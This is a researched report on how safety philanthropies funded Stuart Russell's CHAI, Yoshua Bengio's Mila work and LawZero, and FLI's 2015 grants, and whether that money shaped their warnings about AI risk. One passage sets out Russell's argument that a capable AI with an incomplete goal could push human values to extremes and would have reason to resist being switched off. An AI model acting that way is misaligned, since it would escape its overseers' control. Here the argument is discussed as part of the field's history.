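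In June 2022, an EA Forum page listed Open Philanthropy's support for the centre as just over $17.1 million. The three grants now add up to about $600,000 more, so Open Philanthropy's 2024 revision probably added roughly that amount to the 2021 figure. The same page lists over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations from the movement's supporters, though some of that may have gone through an intermediary. Even if all of it went directly to the centre, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the direct safety-philanthropy money on record.

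These totals leave out the roughly $3.6 million that went to BERI for work with CHAI, of which Open Philanthropy provided about $3 million.

The 2021 grant's five-year term ended around January 2026. No successor was found on the Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy pages about the centre. This is weak evidence that the support has stopped, because funders can take months to publish an award and universities often spend grants more slowly than planned. The latest known support from any safety philanthropy is the Future of Life Institute's $365,000 through BERI in 2023 or 2024.

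With the money added, Russell's timeline looks like this:

| Event | Date or range | Evidence | Donor, route and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument | Early version by 1995, modern version by 2010 | Textbook editions | Not applicable |
| First contact with people already worried | By 9 August 2013 | Conference announcement | Not applicable |
| Accepted it | Probably 2012 or 2013 | Recollection, with slides setting the latest date | Not applicable |
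| Warned of catastrophic risk in public | 9 August 2013, or 19 April 2014 on a stricter reading | Slides; signed article | Not applicable |
| Safety-philanthropy money became a realistic prospect | Between February 2014 and January 2015 | Interview notes; Musk's donation | Open Philanthropy's parent organisation; Future of Life Institute |
| Changed own work | By mid-2015 | Recollection; first safety grant | Not applicable |
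| First award | By 2 July 2015 | Funder's website | Future of Life Institute, about $340,000 for research |
| Later direct awards | August 2016 to January 2021 | Grant databases; centre's announcement | Open Philanthropy, $17.7 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $799,000 |
| Other funding | As of August 2016 | Open Philanthropy's account | US Defense Department, about $280,000; Leverhulme Trust, about $1.5 million |

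### Why Open Philanthropy chose Russell

Russell's first recorded conversation with his future funder took place on 28 February 2014, six months after the Beijing panel. GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, was looking into AI's effects on society and sent Alexander Berger, a research analyst, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, to interview him. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records his view that the case for putting off the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years because many areas of AI were advancing fast. He also said that colleagues sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on the field, and that most of them had been uninterested when he ran a workshop on the long-term picture in the late 1990s.

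The notes contain no request for a grant. Russell suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two working out a technical framework. He thought government science funders might pay for a full programme after that, but were unlikely to do so before. Anyone hoping to profit from AI safety would have found little money available anyway. MIRI, which worked on little else, raised $1,237,557 from all its donors in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). That is less than a quarter of the first grant to Russell's centre.

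According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell consulted other senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed nine days before Russell, and Tom Dietterich. So the funder had heard a range of expert views before it paid for a centre, and it could choose among the experts.

When Open Philanthropy announced the 2016 grant, its staff said Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of, and that this was particularly true of the risks that concerned them most. They also valued his reputation in the field and his skill as a communicator. They had discussed a possible grant with him several times, and the talks became more concrete in 2016, after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for the year.

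Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he was already concerned about catastrophic risk. This explains the link between his views and his funding without assuming that the money shaped his views. It also made his later agreement with Open Philanthropy about the danger likely, so that agreement is not independent support for the funder's judgement.

Open Philanthropy's money determined the scale of Russell's work. He already had about $2.1 million in other funding, made up of the Future of Life Institute grant, $280,000 from the Defense Department's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not plan to announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million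 to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those grants was fierce and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of no one else likely to provide a large sum soon.

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of the first year's budget but about a sixth of the eventual one. It helped him bring in seven senior collaborators from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. At least one of them, Bart Selman of Cornell, was already familiar with AI risk. Russell had recommended him to GiveWell in 2014 as someone to talk to about it. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among its technical advisers.

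Without the grant, Russell would probably have been just as worried, but with only a few students and a smaller audience. An institute makes its director easier for journalists and governments to find, and its graduates take his ideas to other universities. Listeners should allow for the institute's effect when they notice how often his warnings come up.

#### Publicity for the book

Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 for the publicity firm Press Shop to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. According to its description, the grant followed the November 2019 award to CHAI, so the money probably arrived after the book came out that October. Dewey, who had drafted the 2015 research priorities with Russell, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

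The grant was about a tenth of 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave the centre. It promoted conclusions already in print, whereas research funding can produce results that embarrass the funder. It also came closer than any of the other grants to benefiting Russell personally, since authors generally earn royalties on extra sales. It could not have influenced the first edition unless he expected it while writing, and there is no sign that he did.

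### The people Russell knew before 2015

Money is easier to rule out as an influence on Russell than contact with safety researchers. He gave his first dated warning on a panel with Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced Sandberg's appearance in advance, so Russell and the institute were in contact, at least through the conference, before the warning.

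By February 2014 Russell was on the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge risk centre. Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported CHAI, was one of CSER's three founders. In his conversation with GiveWell, Russell mentioned Bostrom's "paperclip argument" and suggested that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. In that argument, a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything people need because it was never instructed to stop.

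The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Russell, Hawking and Tegmark, who co-wrote the April 2014 article, were all advisers to CSER. The article praised four non-profits for doing serious research on the problem: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes in the *Independent* mentioned none of the writers' ties to these groups. By March 2015, MIRI was counting Russell among the prominent thinkers whose views were basically aligned with its own.

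Russell's concern may have led to some of these contacts, since a professor who starts to worry about an unfashionable problem will look for the few people who study it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the argument, came out in 2014, too late to have caused his concern. But Bostrom and Omohundro had made their main arguments years earlier, and Russell's textbook had discussed Omohundro's by 2010.

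Their influence is visible in the case Russell went on to make in slides dating from 2014 or later. Suppose someone gives a very capable machine a goal such as curing cancer, and the goal leaves out some of the things people care about. The machine's best plan will often push those things to extreme values, because the goal doesn't penalize this. A machine can also reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires more computers and money, so even without malice it has a reason to resist being switched off.

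Russell had spent his career on how machines make rational decisions, so he was well placed to see the danger of an incomplete goal for himself. He had also helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching them, and he proposed it as part of the solution. Writing for Edge.org in 2014, he named Omohundro and Bostrom as the sources of the more substantial arguments and said that these remained largely unchallenged. Omohundro is best known for the point about survival and resources.

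Russell's concern was independent of the funders but only partly independent of the people around them. He raised the question himself in 1995, before either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute existed, but much of the argument behind his later warning came from others. He seems to have known that argument for about three years without being persuaded. He told GiveWell that he came to take it seriously because of the speed of progress in AI, which he could judge better than the people who had developed the argument. His warning is best counted as an expert's endorsement of an argument he had time to check.

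## Yoshua Bengio, Mila and LawZero

Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal in July 2017. The usual account of his concern starts later, with ChatGPT. Its abilities alarmed him, he signed an open letter in March 2023, almost six years after the grant, and two years later philanthropies that shared his alarm helped him start LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safe AI. The dates therefore don't rule out a grant as the cause of his concern, as they do for Russell. Judging whether it was the cause depends on what the early grant did and how far to trust his own account of changing his mind.

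### The 2017 grant

Mila was then called the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, or MILA. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes how the money would be split between two universities. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal would receive $1.6 million over four years. The other $800,000 would go to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, professors at McGill University and associate members of MILA.

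Open Philanthropy wanted more good technical research on AI safety and more people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Few professors could help increase their number as much as Bengio, because many of the field's most talented researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to Bengio and several of his students while approaching machine learning researchers, and found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and their own. They expected him to join the community of safety researchers and to encourage his laboratory to do the same.

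Open Philanthropy had more doubts about his plans. Its technical advisers thought parts of his proposed research were quite likely to be valuable but had reservations about other parts. The funder still let him change projects freely, and it hoped his students would develop their own ideas and discuss them with its advisers and other grantees. It was therefore openly trying to influence what people in the laboratory thought about, by introducing them to people who already worked on the subject.

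Open Philanthropy also said that MILA was "already fairly well-funded" and could not use much more. Bengio said he could spend $400,000 a year productively on AI safety, and the funder gave him that amount. Pineau and Precup gave a combined figure of $200,000 a year. Bengio's modest request doesn't look like an attempt to get as much as possible from a new donor, and his laboratory would have had little trouble without the grant.

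Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Bengio after six months and then once a year, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant. It would probably renew if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio had come to understand each other better on how the work would be useful. It would probably stop if he spent half or more of the money on research directions it did not find particularly promising.

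This put pressure on Bengio's choice of projects, but it did not require him to believe or say that AI might cause a catastrophe. Still, a professor who had concluded by 2020 that the subject was a distraction would have struggled to reach a mutual understanding with a funder that had made it a priority.

### Later grants to Mila

Open Philanthropy probably did not renew the grant in 2020. It lists only two grants under the institute's old name, the one from 2017 and another of $237,931. Open Philanthropy's *Mila* dates the second to November 2021 and says it follows the July 2017 support. Open Philanthropy would likely have mentioned a renewal in between. The advisers may have kept their reservations, or Bengio may not have asked for more. He could also have continued the work with other money, since the institute had plenty.

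The grant's end date is also slightly unclear. Four years from July 2017 would end in mid-2021, but Open Philanthropy described the grant as concluding in 2020. The funding may therefore have ended less than two years before Bengio's public warning.

The November 2021 grant paid for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether an AI has interests that people ought to take into account for the AI's own sake. Open Philanthropy gave the Université de Montréal another $210,552 for the same project. Both grants supported postdoctoral researchers and students working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The grants are weak evidence of anyone's concern about catastrophic risk, because whether a machine can suffer is a separate question from whether it might kill people or escape their control. However, researchers in Montreal were working with the institute, one of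 the main centres of that concern, more than a year before Bengio raised the alarm.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a larger grant of $2 million over two years for Mila's research on AI safety, but its description gives no award date. This grant is probably later than the November 2021 one, because the funder listed it under the institute's new name and was still using the old name in 2021. It must also predate the funder's own name change in November 2025, unless the staff left an old description in place. Bengio changed his mind in the middle of that four-year range.

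If the award came in 2022, Mila had new safety funding when Bengio signed the letter, whereas a 2024 award would mean the funder was responding to a scientist who had already spoken out. The later date seems more likely because LawZero began as a project inside Mila, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for that stage. The $2 million may be that contribution, in which case adding it to LawZero's funds would count it twice.

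| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILA, for Bengio's group | July 2017 | $1,600,000 | AI safety research over four years |
| MILA, for Pineau and Precup | July 2017 | $800,000 | AI safety research over four years |
| Mila | November 2021 | $237,931 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood |
| Université de Montréal | Probably late 2021 | $210,552 | The same project |
| Mila | Not known, probably 2022 to 2025 | $2,000,000 | AI safety research over two years |
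| Mila | Not known | $50,000 | Workshop on human-level AI |

Open Philanthropy already knew Jacob Steinhardt, who led the workshop funded by the last of these grants. He had helped to interview Russell for GiveWell in 2014. The table lists the two parts of the 2017 grant separately, so it shows five awards, which total about $4.9 million. Only the $1.6 million in the first row clearly went to Bengio's own group. The rest does not belong on his personal timeline without evidence that he used the money.

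### How Bengio describes his change of mind

Bengio gives the fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted on his website in August 2023. The BBC had reported in May that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In the essay, he denied having said so and explained what had happened.

Bengio writes that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he hardly considered that others might misuse his research, because AI was so far from human abilities. Later he thought more about its effects on society, mainly the good ones. Reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 made him more aware that humanity might not survive if it lost control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not change course, because he still thought AI research was good for the world on balance, given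 some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the existential danger deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future.

Part of Bengio's reasoning then was that human-level AI would probably look quite different from existing systems, so protections would be hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but was content to keep trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought they most lacked.

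When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured. The system had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. As far as he could tell, the designers had only used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years working on a method that might supply the missing reasoning. For these reasons, he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years, with 90% confidence.

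Bengio's concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also raised the question of whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, so signing it counts as a warning about catastrophic risk. If the warning must be in his own words, his August essay qualifies, because he writes there that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

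Bengio says he read more widely on AI safety after the letter, so he seems to have become alarmed mainly by what the machines could do rather than by arguments about controlling them. His expertise helped him judge those capabilities, because he knew which obstacles he had expected to hold AI back and could see them being overcome. By contrast, in 2019 he had already read an argument about the goals a superhuman machine would have, and had set it aside.

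Bengio's account seems reliable in some respects. He wrote it within months of the events and nearly two years before LawZero's launch, and he admits that he had avoided thinking about catastrophic outcomes. But he doesn't mention the 2017 grant. He also describes AI safety as something other people studied, which is odd because his own group had $400,000 a year to study it when he read Russell's book. He may have left the work to students and thought little about it, or he may have regarded it as an ordinary technical problem with no bearing on human survival. Either would also explain how Open Philanthropy could report in 2017 that his perspective overlapped with its own when, by his account, he did not then think the danger was close.

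Other statements by Bengio suggest both earlier and later dates. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, or since around 2013. The examples he gives are discrimination, bias and the concentration of power in few hands, none of which is a catastrophic risk in the sense used here. He also gives his earlier forecast for superhuman AI as 20 to 100 years, slightly shorter than the "decades to centuries" in the essay.

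Bengio gave a simpler account in January 2026, telling Goldman that he had begun to understand the possibility of catastrophic risk roughly three years earlier. But the essay shows that he had understood Russell's version of it by 2019. In 2023 he accepted it as a problem for his own lifetime and his own work. Anyone relying only on the interview would think that was when he first heard of the risk.

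### David Krueger and the 2017 conference

People who already worried about AI were in contact with Bengio before they funded his work. The most detailed claims about this come from readers' comments on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum post about the 2017 award. One commenter recalled meeting Bengio at a conference three years earlier and finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue", and thought that the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had changed his mind. Another wrote that David Krueger, a graduate student of Bengio's, ran AI safety meetings at MILA and had played a significant part in getting Bengio more interested in safety.

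All of this is hearsay. The commenters sympathized with AI safety and were celebrating a grant, so they had reason to see a famous professor as a convert. The conference programme could confirm that Bengio attended, but not that anything he heard there persuaded him. If something did, the effect was limited, because by his own account he remained untroubled for another six years. The commenter was probably describing a change from dismissing safety research to thinking it worth doing, which would have been enough to make a grant possible.

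The claims about Krueger are easier to believe. They describe regular meetings that many people at MILA could have contradicted, and they fit the funder's report that it had spoken to several of Bengio's students. Krueger also later worked on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy paid for some of that work through BERI. Bengio thanks him and fourteen other people in the August 2023 essay, but authors often thank colleagues for comments on a draft, so this shows little more than that the two were in touch in 2023.

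If Krueger was already holding meetings when the grant arrived, the laboratory's interest in safety predated Open Philanthropy's funding. A student interested in safety helped to interest his professor, whose interest attracted the funder, which then paid for more students to work on it. Critics of safety philanthropy usually have the reverse order in mind, with the funding coming before the interest.

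| Event | Date or range | Evidence | Donor, route and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with people already worried | By July 2017, perhaps about 2014 | Funder's account; hearsay for the earlier date | Not applicable |
| Heard the argument | By 2019, very probably by 2017 | Recollection; funder's account | Not applicable |
| Accepted it | Early 2023 | Recollection, with the letter setting the latest date | Not applicable |
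| Warned of catastrophic risk in public | March 2023, or August 2023 at the latest | Signed letter; signed essay | Not applicable |
| Changed own work | Some safety research from 2017; main direction in 2023 | Grant record; his statement at LawZero's launch | Not applicable |
| Safety-philanthropy money became a realistic prospect | First half of 2017 or earlier | Funder's account of its talks with him | Open Philanthropy |
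| First award | July 2017 | Grant database | Open Philanthropy through MILA, $1.6 million for his group |
| Later awards | By June 2025 | LawZero's announcement | Several philanthropies, about $30 million for LawZero |
| Government funding | September 2026 | LawZero's announcement | Canada and Germany, up to C$300 million for LawZero |

### Two readings of the early money

The simplest reading of this timeline is that the grant did not persuade Bengio to worry about AI risk. For more than five years after receiving it in 2017, he was content to work on making AI more capable, even though he had read Russell's book by 2019, had a student in his laboratory who cared about the subject, and got a call from his funder once a year. He changed his mind within a few months of the release of a product that anyone could try. There is also no sign that he was hoping for a renewal at the time. The decision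 on renewal had been due in 2020, nearly three years before he signed the letter.

On the other reading, the grant had a slower effect. It kept people in the laboratory thinking about safety during the years when Bengio wasn't worried, so when ChatGPT surprised him, he already knew the argument and had colleagues to discuss it with. Plenty of senior researchers were just as surprised by ChatGPT and never became alarmed. Bengio's years around students who took the danger seriously might explain some of that difference. Open Philanthropy had hoped for something like this when it spoke of increasing the number of people who understood both subjects.

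Papers could help decide between the two readings. The second becomes more plausible if members of Bengio's group published safety research between 2018 and 2022 that acknowledged the grant, and if he co-authored it or discussed it in talks. If the money mostly paid for general machine learning that the group would have done anyway, it can't have sustained much safety research. His essay counts somewhat against the second reading, because he describes turning to the safety literature only after he was already worried, and he would have had less to catch up on if he had learned it from his students.

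Both readings may be partly true. Even if the second is right, the grant affected how ready Bengio was to be persuaded, while the evidence that persuaded him came from outside. His warning would then be a little less independent than one from someone new to the argument, but the evidence behind it would still count. The first reading fits the dated facts better, but the second is hard to rule out because it predicts almost the same dates.

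#### Pineau and Precup

The co-recipients, Pineau and Precup, offer a rough check on both readings because they took money from the same award, in the same city and for the same agenda. If a safety grant were enough to make its recipients fear a catastrophe, it should have had that effect on them too. Neither has become a standard example of an eminent scientist who came to fear one, as Bengio and Hinton have.

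That is weak evidence, because people can worry without becoming known for it, and reporters looking for an alarmed scientist will contact a Turing Award winner first. The comparison can't show much until what each of them has said about catastrophic risk since 2017 is dated as carefully as Bengio's statements. If both had dismissed the danger, the grant would seem unlikely to cause belief in it. If both had become alarmed in early 2023, ChatGPT would explain the change at least as well as the money.

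Their careers also complicate the comparison. Within months of the award, Pineau was leading a new Montreal laboratory for Facebook and Precup one for DeepMind. Both then worked for companies with far more at stake than a grant of $100,000 a year, while Bengio remained mainly an academic. They also shared half as much money as his group received. Any of these factors could account for a difference between their later views and his.

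### The donors who launched LawZero

Bengio changed the direction of his research in 2023 and launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. It could help with scientific research, or check what other companies' AI agents are about to do and block dangerous actions.

LawZero (2025) named five donors from when it was still growing inside Mila: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. These and any unnamed donors had given about $30 million, all of it philanthropic according to Fortune (2025). LawZero did not publish the individual amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from safety philanthropies in the strict sense and how much from Schmidt Sciences, which mostly funds general science.

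The five names probably represent fewer than five independent funding decisions, since Tallinn is on the Future of Life Institute's board and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation was probably passing on an account holder's gift. LawZero's website now lists its supporters a little more precisely. Tallinn appears twice, once with Founders Pledge and once with a Survival and Flourishing fund held at the Silicon Valley foundation. The site also lists another fund at the same foundation without naming its donor. Open Philanthropy has probably given through that foundation before, so the unnamed fund could belong to a donor already on the list.

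LawZero's funding was much larger than the 2017 grant. Bengio told Axios that $30 million should pay for its basic research for about 18 months (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). That is $20 million a year, or fifty times what he had once said he could usefully spend on AI safety. In 2017 he could have left the subject and lost almost nothing, but by 2025 he had an institution to keep going, with about fifteen staff whose jobs depended on the next round of funding.

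LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation on 25 August 2025. The money was for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and LawZero stressed that the resulting system could also be useful for scientific research and drug discovery. The foundation is best known for its work on poverty and health, so it widens the range of donors more than another safety philanthropy would have. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that LawZero did not disclose the amount but put its total funding at more than $35 million, up from $30 million at the launch. If no other gifts arrived in between, the grant was worth around $5 million.

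### Canada and Germany

Bengio told Axios at LawZero's launch that governments might become backers. In 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised federal support, though LawZero could not yet tell The Logic, a Canadian business publication, how much it was asking for. Britain's AI Security Institute says it chose Scientist AI as one of 60 projects in a research programme that drew more than 800 applications.

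On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, an article on the Canadian technology site BetaKit, describes the money as secured. LawZero's wording, "up to", suggests that some of it may depend on later decisions or on progress with the work. Neither LawZero nor BetaKit gives the split between the two governments. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin, hire more researchers and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

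For comparison with the earlier donations, C$300 million is about US$218 million. This conversion uses a rate of about US$0.726 per Canadian dollar, calculated from Bloomberg's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025), which gives C$92 million as US$66.8 million in December 2025. The rate in September 2026 may have differed by a few per cent, which would hardly affect the result.

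| | Philanthropy | Canada and Germany | Philanthropic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $35 million | None | About 100% |
| If the governments pay half | $35 million | $109 million | About 24% |
| If the governments pay in full | $35 million | $218 million | About 14% |

The philanthropic figure is a minimum, because it dates from August 2025 and LawZero may have raised more since. Even if donors had given $50 million by September 2026, their share of the total would be only about 19% once the two governments had paid in full. The calculation leaves out a British award of unknown size and support from the chip maker NVIDIA, which LawZero mentions on its website. The two governments will become LawZero's largest backers once they have paid about C$48 million, or 16% of what they promised.

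The shares also understate how much LawZero will depend on public money from now on. Bengio estimated that the launch money would last until about December 2026, so most of it should be gone by now. Nearly all the known funding for the next few years is public.

#### Insulation from pressure

At its launch, LawZero said it had chosen to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", which might compromise safety. Bengio told Axios the same day that nobody should want superintelligence in the hands of one person, one company "or even one government". He saw no contradiction between these concerns and taking public money.

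LawZero has since dropped the claim about governments from its description of itself. On its website, it now thanks its "donors and government partners" and promises insulation only from market pressures. The narrower wording also appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *LawZero*, a directory entry that was already online in June 2026, three months before the funding was announced. LawZero might have changed the wording while negotiating with Ottawa, or just in an ordinary rewrite.

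LawZero's non-profit status protects it from one kind of commercial pressure, since it has no shareholders who could demand that it release a product early or sell itself to a larger company. It doesn't protect LawZero from pressure by a funder, whether a ministry or a foundation, that can decline to pay the next instalment. NVIDIA's support slightly complicates even the claim about commercial pressure, because the company earns its money from the race to build more powerful AI.

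LawZero's other defence is its governance. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, was the first member of an advisory council that LawZero set up to help keep it to its mission. Bengio told Goldman that the board would help decide whom to work with and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". Well-known directors offer some protection because they can resign publicly if a government interferes, but they can't replace $218 million in funding.

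Having two governments as funders also helps, as long as neither provides nearly all the money. Their aims overlap only partly with LawZero's. In the statement quoted by BetaKit, Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". A minister with those hopes might be unhappy if LawZero concluded that it was safest to share everything with other countries, or to build nothing for a while. Much depends on terms that neither side has made public, such as who owns the results and what would allow a government to withhold money.

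The new backers make Bengio less dependent on safety philanthropy. He could now lose the Future of Life Institute, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's successor together and still run a large laboratory, so they could do little to him if he publicly disagreed with them about how to make AI safe or how soon the danger might come. He would be in more difficulty if he decided that there was no great danger. Canada and Germany are paying for protection against unsafe AI, as the philanthropies did, and LawZero would struggle to justify either kind of funding without that threat.

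## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants to mainstream researchers

Russell or Bengio could be an exception. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded a larger group, 37 project leaders, all for the same stated purpose. Some had worried about catastrophic risk for years, and others had no known record of concern about it. If a safety-philanthropy grant tends to make researchers fear a catastrophe, some of the researchers with no such record should have begun to warn of one after 2015.

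### From Puerto Rico to the grants

FLI brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference, according to CSER (2015), which helped organise it. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so outsiders can't check who expressed alarm or doubt there. One session dealt with an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly go far beyond human abilities. Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke.

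The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a group photograph with names, which shows 13 of the 37 people who won grants that summer. At least a third of the winners therefore had contact with people worried about AI risk before they received any money from the programme.

Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft then signed the open letter that Russell had drafted, as did the founders of DeepMind. On 15 January Musk announced his $10 million, saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. The letter helped bring in the money, so its first signers could not have counted on a grant, though anyone who had met Musk in Puerto Rico may have hoped for one.

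FLI issued its call for proposals the same month, with a deadline of 1 March. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 groups applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total. FLI invited about a quarter of them to write full proposals by 17 May and announced the 37 winners on 1 July. It planned to give them about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and Musk the rest.

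About 12% of applicants won grants, as did about half of those who reached the full-proposal stage. Applicants had asked for an average of $333,000 each, and the average grant was little more than half of that. One award, far larger than the others, raised the average: $1.5 million for a joint centre of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER in Cambridge (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). FLI's later page on the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a lower total than the original announcement.

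| Total used | Average of all 37 grants | Average without the Oxford-Cambridge centre |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million (announced in July 2015) | $189,000 | $153,000 |
| $6.5 million (FLI's later figure) | $176,000 | $139,000 |

Many of the projects lasted three years, and FLI paid the longer grants as a series of one-year awards, which let it reconsider each year. Open Philanthropy was surprised that a number of those projects had an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A senior professor who lost one of these awards would have lost part of one student's funding, which is a weak reason to profess a belief, especially compared with the millions that later supported Russell's centre.

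### What FLI asked applicants to do

In its call for proposals, reproduced in *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute warned that creating AI with human or superhuman abilities would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Applicants did not have to agree, but they had to propose research that would make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable.

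FLI gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. It also accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones. This condition allowed a wide range of work, and the suggested topics included legal liability for autonomous systems, privacy and labour-market forecasts. A researcher who specialised in checking software for errors could apply without believing that AI would ever threaten human survival.

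FLI also wanted to encourage people to enter areas where they might not have had the opportunity to work before, so it told applicants they didn't need previous publications on the subject. But finalists had to explain how the project fitted into their current research, so the easiest proposal to write was one that extended existing work and pointed out its relevance to safety.

Daniel Dewey, who ran the programme for FLI, described safety to reporters as an ordinary engineering job. He compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer tries to make the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, told *Fortune*'s readers that the disasters in question were practical problems, such as deciding who gets the ticket when a robot runs a red light. Academics who followed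 the press coverage could have seen the programme as funding for reliable software.

FLI said it wanted to "complement, not supplement" conventional funding, by which it meant paying for research that would otherwise not happen. But Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

### Who chose the projects

A panel assembled by FLI screened the initial proposals. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them in late June. FLI paid the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so tax records may not link the grants to FLI or Musk.

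Open Philanthropy offered money partly to influence the process. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, read the first proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would not otherwise have advanced. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants.

Open Philanthropy also estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects ranked below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. If the four that Amodei rescued were not among those eight, about twelve grants, or almost a third, depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided only about 17% of the money. The number could be lower, because FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other budgets.

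FLI's call for proposals had described project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but after the first round FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The expert reviewers had recommended this, and it let FLI fund more projects. It also gave applicants less reason to write a 15-page proposal. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who considered withdrawing but stayed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed.

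It suggested that the same pressure was probably one reason deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, is the method behind ChatGPT and its successors. Bengio and Hinton, who did much to develop it, are not among the 37 project leaders. A few winners worked on it, including Fuxin Li, who studied why image-recognition networks fail after tiny changes to a picture. But the programme did not fund most of the researchers whose later warnings attracted the most attention, so it can't have prompted those warnings directly.

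#### Open Philanthropy's ties to applicants

Open Philanthropy published a list of relationships between its staff and people who took part in the competition. It explained that its staff overlapped with the effective altruism community, whose members often know one another. Besides Dewey's friendship with one of its analysts and its own paid scientific adviser, the list included these ties:

- Five applicants were or had been employees or research associates of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Beckstead, an analyst involved in the decision, had also worked.
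- MIRI was behind two proposals. Its former director had become an analyst at GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts.
- Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had Beckstead as a trustee.
- One applicant was a long-standing donor to GiveWell.

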